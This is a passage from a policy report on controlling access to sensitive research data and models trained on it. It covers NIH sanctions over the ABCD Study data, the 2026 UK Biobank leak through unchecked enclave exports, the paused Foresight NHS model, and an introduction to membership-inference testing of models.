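### Sanctions that could not recover the data

The three-year ban was the most severe penalty the NIH had ever imposed on a researcher. The agency also told Cleveland State to make sure that Pesta and the Dutch server's operators destroyed the data, and questioned whether the university had trained its staff properly. This threatened the university's standing and gave it a reason to act. Its own investigation found further misconduct, and a committee that included union officials unanimously supported dismissing Pesta.

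These sanctions worked on Pesta but had much less effect on Fuerst, who had no access of his own for the NIH to withdraw. The two had analysed the Philadelphia data on a computer in Pesta's home. Pesta said he had destroyed his copy but couldn't rule out that Fuerst had made another. In August 2021 the NIH cited Fuerst's apparent possession of the data and his refusal to destroy them. He and his colleagues have kept publishing, and their 2024 book refers to the ABCD Study about 200 times.

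The case doesn't fit neatly into either kind of harm described in the first section. The ABCD Study's *What happened that led to the New York Times article of 1/24/2026?* assures participants that nobody exposed their names or addresses. The harm came from what the group did with the data and fell on Black people in general, including many who had never taken part. In this respect it resembles capability harm. Removing the children's names did not prevent it, and the ABCD Study's *Good open science improves the lives of America’s youth* acknowledges that technical safeguards cannot prevent misuse in analysis and interpretation.

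The leaders of both studies decided not to tell the families. The ABCD organisers feared that telling them would do more harm than good, while a leader of the Philadelphia study said it had seemed unnecessary because nobody had revealed the children's identities. Several ABCD families told McIntire that they should have been told and would not have taken part had they known. Their objection is strong, because the organisers had promised to guard the data closely, and a family that doesn't know about a breach can't decide whether to stay in the study.

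Protection against this kind of misuse also depends on what the custodian considers harmful. Within weeks of President Trump taking office in 2025, the NIH revised its access guidelines for one large genetic database. According to McIntire, the guidelines' description of stigmatising research no longer mentioned skin colour, ancestry or ethnicity. A committee applying the new wording may have less reason to refuse a project like Pesta's, even if the applicant describes it honestly.

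### How many incidents the NIH knows about

The GAO obtained details of 40 violations that the NIH confirmed between July 2018 and May 2024.

| Type of violation | Number |
|---|---|
| Publication did not cite the NIH database | 10 |
| Research outside the approved request | 7 |
| Security breach, such as a compromised server | 7 |
| Research outside the limits on reuse | 3 |
| Access by unapproved users | 3 |
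| Identifiers left in the data | 3 |
| Other | 7 |

The auditors did not regard a missing citation as a failure of data management or security, so they considered 30 of the 40 incidents more serious. The NIH imposed penalties in eight of the 40 and was still investigating nine in September 2024. It often imposed none on researchers who reported their own mistakes and corrected them quickly. That leniency makes sense because the NIH depends heavily on such reports.

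The NIH learned of the violations from researchers' own reports, from whistleblowers, and from its committees' reviews of renewal and close-out forms. It did not routinely check whether users encrypted the data or controlled physical access to their servers, and said comprehensive checks would be difficult with so much research to oversee. The GAO recommended proactive monitoring and warned that the NIH might be missing unreported violations.

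McIntire found a longer record in government documents, with at least 63 incidents since 2007. The NIH points out that it has approved more than 92,000 requests in that time, which works out to about one known incident per 1,500 approvals. This ratio doesn't reliably measure how often users break the rules, because it leaves out undetected incidents and the number of approvals is hard to reconcile with the 47,200 requests that the GAO reported for a single year. The two agencies probably count requests differently.

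The NIH's All of Us programme, which is collecting genetic and health data from at least a million Americans, is an example of how access could be supervised more closely. Researchers must analyse the data in an enclave. The programme conducts random audits, and its software raises an alert if someone moves a large amount of data or an unauthorised user logs in from abroad. Users may not publish results that correspond to fewer than 20 participants.

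Even so, auditors from the health department's inspector general started a forbidden download of participants' records. They only had to tick a box saying that they understood the policy, according to DHInsights. The operator admitted that its software couldn't tell sensitive files from harmless results, so it relied on warnings and later monitoring. Alder, a reporter at FedScoop, says the NIH had not told the operator to classify genomic data as high risk. The NIH told the auditors that other controls compensated, but an alert after a download can't recover the file. UK Biobank's enclave had a similar weakness, with worse consequences.

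Since the ABCD data was misused, the NIH has required users to take training and pass a test before they get access to it. This should help people avoid breaking the rules by accident, but it would not have stopped Pesta's collaborators, who understood the rules well enough to plan a way around them.

### Applying the rule to hazardous models

A custodian of hazardous data could adopt the NIH's basic rule with little change. If the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre did so, a researcher who trained a model on its forum archive could share the weights only with other licensees. The NIH wrote its rule to protect confidentiality, but the rule restricts the weights whatever they contain, so it would also limit the spread of a dangerous capability, which the Centre's present term does not do.

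Deletion is the weak part, because a university can show that it erased the copies it knew about, but nobody can prove that none is left. A model the size of METAGENE-1, with 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. The NIH couldn't make Fuerst destroy a set of data files even when it knew his name and suspected that he had them. Bloomfield and colleagues propose training inside an enclave for the most dangerous pathogen data. This would be safer because the custodian would hold the only copy of the weights and could delete it without relying on anyone's word.

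Deleting a model when a project ends may also be the wrong goal. Medical researchers can often publish their findings and move on, but a malware classifier or sewage monitor is useful only while someone keeps running and updating it. Its custodian needs a way to keep it in service after the original team leaves, as IBBIS does with the data and code from Microsoft's screening study.

The rule also applies only to models trained on restricted data. It would not have covered Claude Mythos Preview if, as Anthropic suggests, that model's hacking skill came from general coding ability. The rule could not be used unchanged to control models of viruses either, because the NIH's December draft would apply the genomic policy only to human data. Pathogen genomes would need separate rules.

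One of the newer NIH terms for software developers would be easier to adapt. It requires developers' institutions to declare that they know of no significant potential for the work to harm participants, wider groups or national security, and to report any they learn of within 24 hours. A custodian could require the same declaration and reporting for a trained model's capabilities. This might lead an honest laboratory to report an unexpected hazard early, but it wouldn't prevent a dishonest one from signing a false declaration.

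Misuse of a hazardous model would also be harder to notice. Other scientists caught Pesta because he published a paper, and the annual reports that the NIH requires mainly cover results and publications. One of his collaborators, Emil Kirkegaard, had suggested in an email that data would be useful even for analyses they never published. Someone who uses a model to write malware has good reason to hide it, so a custodian who relies on publications to detect misuse could miss it entirely. Usage records would be more helpful, but only a host has them.

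The NIH already allows a form of hosting for genetic data. An imputation server fills in missing parts of a genome by comparing it with a reference panel, a collection of other people's genomes. Users upload their own data and receive encrypted results, but never the panel. The server deletes the results after seven days. In December the NIH asked whether approved users should be allowed to build such servers from restricted data if they guard against attacks, meet its security standards, and the NIH or another federal agency funds or operates the server. It has not proposed the same for generative models. If it allowed this, the heart disease laboratory could delete its own copy of the model and other scientists could still use the one on the server.

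## UK Biobank: an enclave whose outputs were not checked

The NIH still lets approved scientists download most of its restricted genetic data. UK Biobank, a British charity that holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 volunteers, stopped nearly all downloads in 2024 and moved researchers into an enclave. But it did not inspect the files they exported from it, and in April 2026 participants' records appeared for sale on a Chinese shopping site. UK Biobank closed the enclave to all researchers, and it was still closed six months later.

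### From downloads to a platform

Volunteers joined UK Biobank between 2006 and 2010. They answered questions about their health and lifestyle, gave biological samples and agreed to let researchers follow their medical records. Scientists at universities and companies around the world can apply to use the data for health research in the public interest.

When UK Biobank began sharing the data in 2012, approved researchers downloaded them to their own computers. Their institutions signed UK Biobank's data use agreement, called a Material Transfer Agreement, which forbade them to pass the data on and required them to delete their copies when the project ended. At first each project received only the data it needed to test a stated hypothesis. From about 2016 UK Biobank also supplied broader datasets for exploratory work, so a typical copy probably revealed more about each person.

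The charity then arranged to sequence every participant's genome, which took five years and cost over £200 million, according to Bio-IT World's *UK Biobank Pivoting to Platform-Only Model For Big Data Sharing* (2024). The files were too large for most laboratories to download, so Wellcome, a research foundation, paid £20 million for an online platform where researchers could analyse them. UK Biobank opened it to all approved researchers in September 2021. The platform mainly solved a storage problem, and researchers could still download everything except the whole genomes.

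UK Biobank made the platform the default in mid-2024, and in August of that year it finished blocking downloads of the data it supplied. By then, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had downloaded copies. About 3,000 of those projects were still running and could keep their copies until their contracts ended. Some scientists who work with medical images objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed, so UK Biobank granted exemptions, which about 200 institutions still held in 2026.

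| Period | Where researchers worked | What they could take away |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2021 | Their own computers | All the data supplied to their project |
| 2021 to mid-2024 | Their own computers or the platform | Everything except whole genomes |
| August 2024 to April 2026 | The platform, with some exemptions | Files they had made themselves, uninspected |
| Reopening planned from late 2026 | The platform | Nothing at first, then inspected results |

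### How a results file could contain participants' records

UK Biobank marked each file it supplied as non-downloadable, and the platform blocked its export. But researchers need to export graphs and statistics to publish them, so the platform let them download files they had created, without checking the contents. A user could open a table of participants' records, alter it, save it as a new file and download that file as if it were a research result. UK Biobank prohibited this only through its policy, which it explained in compulsory training.

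UK Biobank says it followed the Five Safes, and it based its claim to "safe outputs" on its review of researchers' publications. That review can identify a paper that reveals too much or strays from the approved project, but it misses any stolen table that nobody publishes.

In 2025 UK Biobank agreed with NHS England and the government not to put family doctors' records on its platform until it had an output check. It started work on the specification that spring and invited bids from suppliers in February 2026. A month later, the privacy campaign group medConfidential wrote in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the charity seemed to be running its enclave "without output checking", and that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes.

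Hospital diagnoses were already on the platform, so anyone who thought unchecked exports made it too dangerous to add family doctors' records had good reason to worry about the diagnoses too. UK Biobank delayed checking exports because it wanted software to do it, and it estimated that manual checks would take more than 80 full-time staff. At a guess of £60,000 each, they would cost about £5 million a year. That is a lot for a charity, but not much compared with the cost of sequencing the genomes. UK Biobank could also have inspected a random sample of exports while it waited, which would at least have given users a reason to fear getting caught.

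### Three listings on a shopping site

On 14 April 2026, a researcher who asked to remain anonymous, and who was presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to report that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. According to the report by UK Biobank's Oversight Committee, which the board set up to investigate, staff looked through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most listings offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could download free from other websites. Three appeared to offer the records of individual participants.

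| Project that the listing led to | What the seller offered | Institution's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Second Xiangya Hospital | Records of all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes | An unregistered postgraduate used a colleague's login |
| Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, working with China-Japan Union Hospital | Code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot of participant data | None that accounts for the screenshot |
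| Tongji Hospital | Unclear from the listing; a sample contained some health outcomes | An unregistered temporary employee used a registered researcher's account |

For the first listing, UK Biobank staff posed as a buyer and got the seller to send screenshots. They compared the screenshots with the charity's internal records and traced them to a project at Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher said that a postgraduate had admitted exporting the data and offering them for sale, and had since been made to delete them.

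Identifiers in the second listing's screenshot matched those UK Biobank had given to the Beijing Chao-Yang project. That project's lead researcher obtained a dataset from the seller and said it was not the one the project had received. UK Biobank examined the dataset and agreed. It had supplied that dataset to a different project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. So the seller may have had data from two projects, and the committee could not say how the Beijing identifiers got into the listing.

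The third seller's description was too vague to trace, so a company that monitors the internet for UK Biobank obtained a sample, which led to Tongji Hospital. The hospital said it had inspected the temporary employee's storage devices and found no other UK Biobank data.

In these cases the identifiers helped to show whose copy had leaked, much like the watermarks that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for pathogen data. The identifiers don't always work. On 25 April another anonymous informant accused MUMDATA, a Chinese data-analysis and training company, of using participant data without permission, and supplied a sample. UK Biobank could not link the sample conclusively to any project, although it traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to a project at Soochow University.

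### What the committee could not establish

Most of this account comes from the institutions whose researchers broke the rules, and the committee acknowledges that it had little chance to verify the account independently. A hospital that hopes to regain access has a reason to blame an unregistered outsider instead of an approved scientist. Its account may still be true, but UK Biobank would need other evidence, such as login records, to confirm it.

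The committee believes that all three sellers got their data from the platform. But the Second Xiangya project had been running for several years and also held data it had downloaded earlier. If the seller used that older copy, an output check on the platform would not have prevented the leak. The hospital's explanation points to the platform, so that is still the more likely source.

It is also unclear whether anyone bought the data. DW reported that technology minister Ian Murray told Parliament the vendor did not believe there had been any purchases. But Xianyu only advertises goods, so sellers have to deliver data some other way, and some of the listings mentioned Quark Cloud Drive, Alibaba's storage service. A seller could have agreed a price and sent the files without Xianyu recording a sale. Both UK Biobank's contractor and the Beijing researcher obtained data from sellers.

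Murray also said that at least one dataset offered for sale appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers. UK Biobank had seen only screenshots from the seller, so it doesn't know how much data that person held. The campaign group medConfidential declared in its *reply to smc exchange* (2026) that "It has all leaked" and criticised the committee for not telling people so. The committee's evidence doesn't show that all the data leaked, but it doesn't rule that out.

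The committee was not fully independent. According to UK Biobank, it consisted of three of the charity's trustees, two outside members of the charity's Information Governance Committee and an independent security expert. Its chair, Bernard Taylor, also led the committees responsible for risk and information governance. Its secretary was UK Biobank's general counsel, who had helped to handle the incident and was among the executives the committee interviewed. The report is quite frank about the charity's failures, but an outside investigator might have pressed harder on why the charity waited so long for an output check.

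### Vetting, contracts and borrowed accounts

UK Biobank checks that an institution has a record of health research, that each researcher belongs to a recognised organisation, and that neither is under sanctions. Those checks could not stop the two unregistered people at Second Xiangya and Tongji, who had not applied. If the hospitals' statements are right, both got in through the accounts of people who had passed the checks, much as contractors reached Claude Mythos Preview with a key that was not meant for them.

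The platform already used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after the password and which UK Biobank had added in response to earlier security alerts. But a registered researcher can still approve a login for a colleague or leave a session open on a shared computer. The committee doesn't say whether the two account holders knew what was happening. If they did, social remedies are better, such as registering new team members quickly so nobody needs to borrow an account, and holding account owners responsible for how their accounts are used.

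The number of researchers also made supervision difficult. UK Biobank had more than 28,000 on its mailing list in April, while Anthropic now allows at most 75 people per organisation to use its more dangerous cyber tools. A custodian can hardly know how so many researchers share offices and passwords, so it has to rely on their institutions to supervise them.

The Material Transfer Agreement made the institutions responsible and required each to declare every year that the right people were registered and that it was following the rules. These declarations could not reveal violations that the institution itself didn't know about. The agreement was more useful after the breach, when it gave UK Biobank clear grounds to ban Second Xiangya, Beijing Chao-Yang, China-Japan Union and Tongji. But UK Biobank banned Beijing Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union before it understood their part in the breach,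 and says it may reconsider those two bans.

### Monitoring and logs

The company that supplies UK Biobank's platform reported suspicious activity, including unusual downloads, but only after it had happened. Another company searched the internet and the dark web for leaked data. Neither company's monitoring led UK Biobank to the listings. The committee's independent risk expert concluded that the charity might never have learned of them without the anonymous email.

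Such detection is difficult on a busy research platform, where thousands of scientists download files of many sizes at odd hours and a table of stolen records can look like a large set of results. But a search for "UK Biobank" on Xianyu, a well-known Chinese marketplace, would have found the listings, and that is roughly how staff found them once someone told them where to look. The listings were missed mostly because earlier searches had apparently not included Xianyu.

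The platform also kept audit logs, but UK Biobank had to get backup copies from its supplier after the incident. The copies go back to mid-2024, and the committee warns that they may be incomplete. When the committee reported in June, UK Biobank had only begun to review them. Logs like these could show which account exported a file, when, and perhaps from where, which would help to check what the hospitals said.

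Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, use the incident to argue that custodians should keep supervising data after they approve access, and that logs need to be tied to institutions' responsibility for what happens next. *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (*Nature*, 2026) makes a similar argument and calls for an international agreement on auditing data use in real time, backed by legal sanctions. The first proposal is more practical because UK Biobank could hire people to read its logs this year, while an international agreement would need cooperation from governments that disagree on many other issues.

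### Files that researchers posted on GitHub

Researchers had already been exposing participants' records by accident before the sellers acted deliberately in April. Journals commonly ask scientists to publish the code behind their results, and many scientists put it on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Some uploaded data files along with it. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* reports that a Guardian investigation in March 2026 found dozens of such exposures. One dataset contained millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 participants.

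Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, counted 110 legal notices that UK Biobank had sent to GitHub, targeting 197 code repositories by 170 developers. Rocher published the count in April, under the username Cynddl, in *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*. The notices rely on US copyright law, which lets an owner demand that a website remove copied material, and they often name particular files rather than a whole repository.

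This is one of the few cases where outsiders can estimate how often approved users expose data. *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* (Rocher and Morley, 2026) reports that more than 22,000 researchers have used the data. If all 170 developers were among them, about one in 130 had exposed files that UK Biobank wanted removed. The earlier sections on DarkBERT and the Cambridge archive illustrated the risk of a leak with a chance of one in a thousand, which looks optimistic by comparison. The two figures measure different things, since the UK Biobank exposures were mostly accidental and some of the developers may have copied files from others. But the UK Biobank count also leaves out any exposures that nobody noticed.

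UK Biobank now scans code-sharing sites every day, according to its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories*. A program searches current files and all their earlier versions for participant identifiers, because a file deleted from GitHub can survive in the project's history. AI agents then read the project to judge whether it exposes real data, and a person checks their findings. UK Biobank asks the researcher to remove the files or sends a legal notice.

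### Copies made before the enclave existed

Researchers can accidentally upload participants' records only if they have copies on their own computers, and scanning does not remove those copies. The committee found that about 1,500 institutions had downloaded data before the platform became the default. Around 700 institutions whose contracts had expired had failed to confirm that they had deleted their data. In April 2026, about 1,200 projects still legitimately held downloaded data and were due to finish by April 2027.

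An output check cannot do anything about these copies, so the committee recommended that UK Biobank get confirmation of every deletion and audit some of the institutions. The Material Transfer Agreement had long allowed this, but UK Biobank let hundreds of confirmations go missing.

UK Biobank has since found a better way to press institutions to delete data. In *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026), the charity's chief executive, says that researchers can return to the platform only if they and their institutions have completed their training and annual reports and confirmed deletion for every project that has ended. A university that wants its scientists back on the platform now has a strong reason to track down an old hard drive. The rule gives no such reason to an institution that has lost interest in UK Biobank, and a signed confirmation doesn't prove that the data was deleted, as the NIH found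 with its own deletion rule.

### Whether anyone could identify a participant

UK Biobank removes names, addresses, exact dates of birth and NHS numbers from the data before researchers see it. It also withholds rare occupations, hospital names and unedited clinical notes, and blurs faces in brain scans. After the Guardian's investigation, the chief executive, Rory Collins (2026), reassured participants that in 14 years the charity had "no evidence of any of you being unwillingly identified". The word "unwillingly" excludes a case the Guardian had reported, in which the participant cooperated.

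Rocher and Morley replied in an editorial for the medical journal *BMJ* that UK Biobank was playing down the danger. They argued that the combination of common facts about a person's background and health is often unique, so someone who knows a few of them can find that person's record, even in an incomplete dataset.

The April data could include sex and month and year of birth, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026). Most participants were between 40 and 69 when they joined, so there are about 360 possible birth months, or 720 combinations of month and sex. As a rough estimate, each combination would match about 700 of the 500,000 participants. Someone who also knew the date and reason for one of a participant's hospital visits could usually narrow those 700 to a single record, and then read that person's other diagnoses.

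A stranger would rarely know all this, but a former partner, a colleague or a journalist might. The risk is therefore small for most participants and much larger for a few, such as public figures whose illnesses have been in the news.

The committee treats the lack of known cases as a rate of less than one in 500,000 over 14 years. This is poor evidence of a low rate, because someone who looks up an acquaintance's psychiatric history has no reason to tell UK Biobank. The committee itself admits that research on the subject lacks "hard evidence and probabilistic rigour", and recommends commissioning more, including on what new AI models could do. Until that work is done, UK Biobank cannot fairly call the risk negligible, though it can say that it knows of no victim.

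### The response

UK Biobank's staff confirmed by midday on 15 April that the listings were genuine, and the chief executive learned of them that afternoon. The charity notified the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, on 17 April and the government on 20 April. The full board learned of the listings on 21 April. Alibaba removed them and set up automatic searches to catch new ones.

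The platform stayed open until 23 April, nine days after the tip, so anyone else who had found the same trick could have kept using it. UK Biobank shut the platform that morning, shortly before Murray told the House of Commons, and stopped all running analyses. At 12:15 it emailed 28,582 researchers to say it expected to reopen in early May, a timeline the committee later called unrealistic.

UK Biobank took longer to tell participants, sending about 313,000 emails between 28 April and 1 May and posting the last of 112,000 letters on 7 May. Many had already heard the news from the media, and the committee found that the delay upset them more than anything else. Even so, by 22 May only 158 had confirmed that they wanted to withdraw, about one in 2,700 of those contacted, and another 109 were undecided. The low withdrawal rate is useful evidence for custodians who are reluctant to tell participants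 about misuse, as the organisers of the ABCD Study were.

The committee made nine recommendations, and the board accepted all of them on 1 June:

1. Tell a committee of the board about serious incidents within 24 hours.
2. Be able to contact every participant on the same day.
3. Commission an outside review of the charity's own computer security.
4. Review how it approves researchers and supervises their work.
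5. Set up a security team that actively looks for misuse.
6. Get downloaded copies deleted, and audit the results.
7. Stop participants' records from leaving the platform.
8. Commission research into the risk of identifying people.
9. Decide how much risk the board is willing to accept.

The sixth and seventh would do most to prevent another leak. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre thought blocking downloads of participants' records was the most important change, because the old system had depended on trust.

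On 2 July the government published its own guidance on how custodians should make such data available, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). The guidance is built around the Five Safes framework, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). UK Biobank already claimed to follow that framework before the breach, so the guidance will help only if someone checks what a custodian means by each of the five "safes".

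The ICO questioned UK Biobank, which replied by 5 May. The ICO's criminal investigators opened a separate inquiry into whether someone outside UK Biobank had broken section 170 of the Data Protection Act. As of early December 2026, the ICO does not appear to have announced a decision in either matter.

### Checking what leaves the platform

UK Biobank's first plan was much weaker than an output check. In April Collins told participants that the charity would strictly limit the size of exported files and monitor exports every day. But file size is a poor guide to what a file contains. A stolen table with ten short values for each of 500,000 people might take up 20 megabytes, while a geneticist's legitimate results, with one line for each of 10 million genetic variants, could easily take up 500 megabytes. A limit high enough to allow the geneticist's results would also allow the stolen table.

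An output check examines the contents of a file instead. The reviewer should see averages, counts or the effects of genes, and should stop any results file that has one row per person. UK Biobank plans to start with manual checks on a limited number of files, then automate them. The first part of the automated system will hold each file a user wants to export, and the second will use AI to decide whether to release it. Collins promised participants that the system would be finished around the end of 2026 and told researchers early 2027, but under the committee's timetable, the AI part will not be ready until between April and June 2027.

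Either kind of check would make an incident like April's much harder, because users could no longer simply rename a table and download it. The committee says such an incident "should no longer be possible" once either check is running, but a determined user could still hide records in a file that looks like results or photograph the screen, and a tired reviewer might miss a small table among hundreds of legitimate ones. A trained model is even harder to check, and the committee warns that one might reproduce participants' records.

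The platform will also block uploads from untrusted sources, according to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* This is sensible because users could otherwise bring in software to disguise data before export.

### A slow reopening

UK Biobank planned to readmit researchers in stages from September 2026. At first they would be able to analyse data but not download results. Manual output checks would follow later in the year, and automated ones after that. Before this could start, outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, and the public bodies that supply health records had to approve.

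The platform did not reopen in September. On 14 September a researcher asked on UK Biobank's message board whether users could at least continue their analyses, if downloads were the problem. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), Collins announced on 22 October that an independent security company had found that the platform met its requirements, but he was still waiting for approval from the government and the health-data bodies. By 26 November the University of Manchester was inviting its researchers to a December meeting about the staged reopening and what they could export from the platform (*UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, 2026), which suggests that approval had arrived or was close.

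### What the closure cost and what it protected

Scientists have published more than 18,000 papers with UK Biobank data, so even a closure of a few months delays a lot of work. Researchers wrote to the charity about missed thesis deadlines, conference papers and funders' milestones. UK Biobank's *Ongoing closure of the UKB-RAP* acknowledged "serious consequences for researchers". The charity waived storage charges and extended every project by six months, which helps a laboratory with secure funding more than a doctoral student whose grant is running out. It also closed the applications under review, so those scientists have to apply again, according to UK Biobank's *My application was under review when the UKB-RAP closed* (2026).

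The closure stopped anyone from using the known gap to take out more data. That justified a short interruption, because UK Biobank did not know how many users had discovered the gap, and leaked health records can't be made secret again. The case for keeping everyone out for over six months is weaker. Blocking all exports would have closed the gap while letting people continue their analyses, and UK Biobank planned to begin the reopening this way. The researcher who suggested this in September made a reasonable proposal, though the charity may have needed some time to make the block reliable and to satisfy the bodies that supply its health records.

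The closure also penalised scientists who had moved to the platform as UK Biobank had asked. They lost access overnight, while scientists with older downloaded copies still had the data on their own computers, where UK Biobank could not see how they used it or stop them from posting it online. If UK Biobank had introduced an output check earlier, platform users would have avoided most of the disruption, and the charity could have used those months to pursue the 700 institutions that had never confirmed deleting their data.

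## Foresight: can a model trained inside an enclave be let out?

Output checks like the one UK Biobank is adding are much less effective on a trained model than on a table of participants' records. Foresight is the largest British test of this problem. Researchers trained it on about 57 million people's records, inside an enclave run by NHS England, which manages the health service in England. NHS England paused the project in June 2025 after doctors' organisations objected, and the model has stayed inside the enclave.

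### An autocomplete for medical histories

*Foresight* (2022) describes an earlier version that picked out disorders, drugs and procedures from the text of hospital documents, turned them into codes and forecast which codes would come next. According to NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a London research centre, the team trialled it in two NHS trusts.

The national version, built at University College London and King's College London, is trained on records that are already coded. Each admission, diagnosis or vaccination becomes a token, and the model learns to predict the next token in a patient's history. To estimate a patient's risk, users can generate many possible futures for that patient. If 30 out of 1,000 futures include a heart attack, the estimated risk is 3%.

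NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes training data of over 10 billion events, of more than 40,000 types, from November 2018 to December 2023. The project's slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), list about 8 billion events from eight datasets. In *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*, Ball (2025) reported that the team used Meta's Llama 2.

Foresight's stated purpose was to help clinicians and planners predict health outcomes after the Covid-19 pandemic. At the launch in May 2025, the team also spoke of predicting heart attacks and new diagnoses early enough to prevent harm. This wider aim caused trouble because some of the data came with a promise that it would be used only for Covid-related work.

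### Who approved the project

During the pandemic, NHS England began collecting coded records from family doctors (GPs) for Covid-19 purposes. It gave a research consortium access to these and other records under a single data sharing agreement. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), coordinated the consortium and ran its own approvals board for new studies.

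*Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint by the campaign group medConfidential, describes how the board reviewed studies. The board could approve a study, attach conditions or refuse, and took about a month on average. Members of the public helped to review proposals. But NHS England had told GPs that a panel from their profession would review uses of their data. medConfidential found no sign in the public minutes that this panel or NHS England's independent Advisory Group for Data had considered an AI model.

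The advisory group's minutes for 15 May (NHS England, 2025) support the complaint. A week after the launch, the group heard that this use of data was "novel" and that staff were still working on the governance of such projects. That work should have come before the training. An approval process designed for ordinary statistical studies during an emergency was poorly suited to a generative model of nearly the whole population.

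### The objection and the pause

The Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) and the doctors' union, the British Medical Association (BMA), have a joint committee on GP computer systems. They said they had not known that anyone was using the Covid data to train an AI model, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the data protection regulator, the ICO. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the RCGP, said in a statement (RCGP, 2025) that patients need to trust that nobody will use their data beyond what they have permitted.

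NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer carried out a review. It had already told the researchers to start no new projects under the agreement, and it would bring the last pending ones to its advisers (NHS England, 2025, minutes for 5 June). According to medConfidential, the advisers met a week later and did not support most of these projects, although HDR UK's board had already approved them.

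The dispute also worried people who ran other enclaves. OpenSAFELY depends on the trust of the same GPs. Its oversight board asked NHS England to make clear that the platform had nothing to do with Foresight (OpenSAFELY, 2025).

Foresight was still paused in the second half of 2026. In August its researchers published a preprint, which medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* quotes. When NHS England stopped their access, they had trained several versions of the model and measured its predictions on test records, but had not asked to export any results. medConfidential adds that the researchers have never put the project to the advisory group, which would be the obvious way to restart it.

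The ICO's conclusions are harder to establish because it does not appear to have published them. According to medConfidential, which is a party to the dispute, the ICO found that the researchers had not followed NHS England's rules, but also that NHS England, not HDR UK, was legally responsible for the data, so the complaint against HDR UK no longer applied. When someone requested the ICO's correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, the ICO withheld part of the material, according to its log of information requests (*IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025).

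The government has since changed the disputed rule. medConfidential reports that a legal direction issued in 2026 allows other uses of the pandemic GP data. This may make a future model like Foresight easier to approve, but it doesn't settle whether the researchers had permission for the first one.

### The defence and the critics

The project's defenders mostly argue that the data and the model were contained. Approved researchers worked inside the enclave, and neither the data nor the model could leave it. Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks supplied computing power without access to either. According to the slides, the model and its predictions are covered by the same agreement as the data and can be used only for research related to Covid-19. medConfidential complains that the launch publicity barely mentioned the Covid-19 limit, but Digital Health's *Researchers pilot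 AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) reported it the next day.

The defenders also describe the data as de-identified, and NIHR UCLH BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* overstates this by saying "personal information has been stripped away". NHS England removes names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers, but a code still links everything that happened to one patient, so a few known facts can be enough to find someone's record, as with UK Biobank's data. medConfidential gives the example of a woman with three children, because the dates on which she gave birth are almost certainly unique to her. DESIblitz reported that Michael Chapman, a senior data official at NHS England, accepted that nobody could completely rule out a person being spotted in such data.

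Patients also had little say. medConfidential says the collection left out people who had told their GP not to share their records, but NHS England, relying on the pandemic exception, did not apply the separate national opt-out. ZME Science points out that a patient who objects after training can't have their record removed from the model.

Containment worked. Even medConfidential's complaint described the model as sitting in a locked folder under NHS England's control and said there was "no urgency". NHS England could halt the whole project by closing the researchers' access, whereas the NIH could not get back the children's data that Pesta's collaborators had kept. But containment does not address the objection that the researchers should not have been using the data for this purpose. The doctors learned of that use from the project's own publicity, and no audit had flagged it.

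medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) asks how the team could praise the model in a press release if no result had ever passed an output check. It suggests that either the praise had no basis or the researchers had broken the enclave's rules. A more innocent possibility is that people who had seen good results inside the enclave spoke hopefully about the model without repeating any numbers. Even so, ministers and journalists were endorsing a model that nobody outside the enclave could check.

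### Why a model is harder to check than a table

A reviewer can read a table of results and, if a cell shows that two people in a small town have a rare disease, delete the cell or merge it with a neighbouring town's. This work is already slow. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) describes it as complex and often costly, and cites warnings that enclaves lack the staff to do it.

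Foresight is a file of several gigabytes, and a single patient's history may have slightly changed millions of the numbers in it. A reviewer can't identify the numbers that hold a diagnosis or delete them without affecting predictions for everyone else. What the model reveals also depends on what people ask it, so a reviewer who gets a thousand harmless answers may still have missed a question that would produce a harmful one.

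Some simpler models pose a greater privacy risk. A "nearest neighbour" classifier makes predictions by comparing a new patient with stored patient records, so exporting the classifier also exports those records. A reviewer who knows the method can spot this, but to check whether a neural network like Foresight reveals patient data, the custodian has to attack the model and examine its output.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

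The usual attack is membership inference, which also concerned the NIH. It exploits the fact that models tend to assign higher probabilities to records they were trained on. The tester needs some records that the researchers used for training and similar ones that they held back. The tester then flags any record whose probability is above some threshold as a training record.

The true-positive rate is the share of training records that the tester correctly flags. The false-positive rate is the share of held-back records that the tester flags by mistake. Attacker advantage is the first minus the second:

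advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

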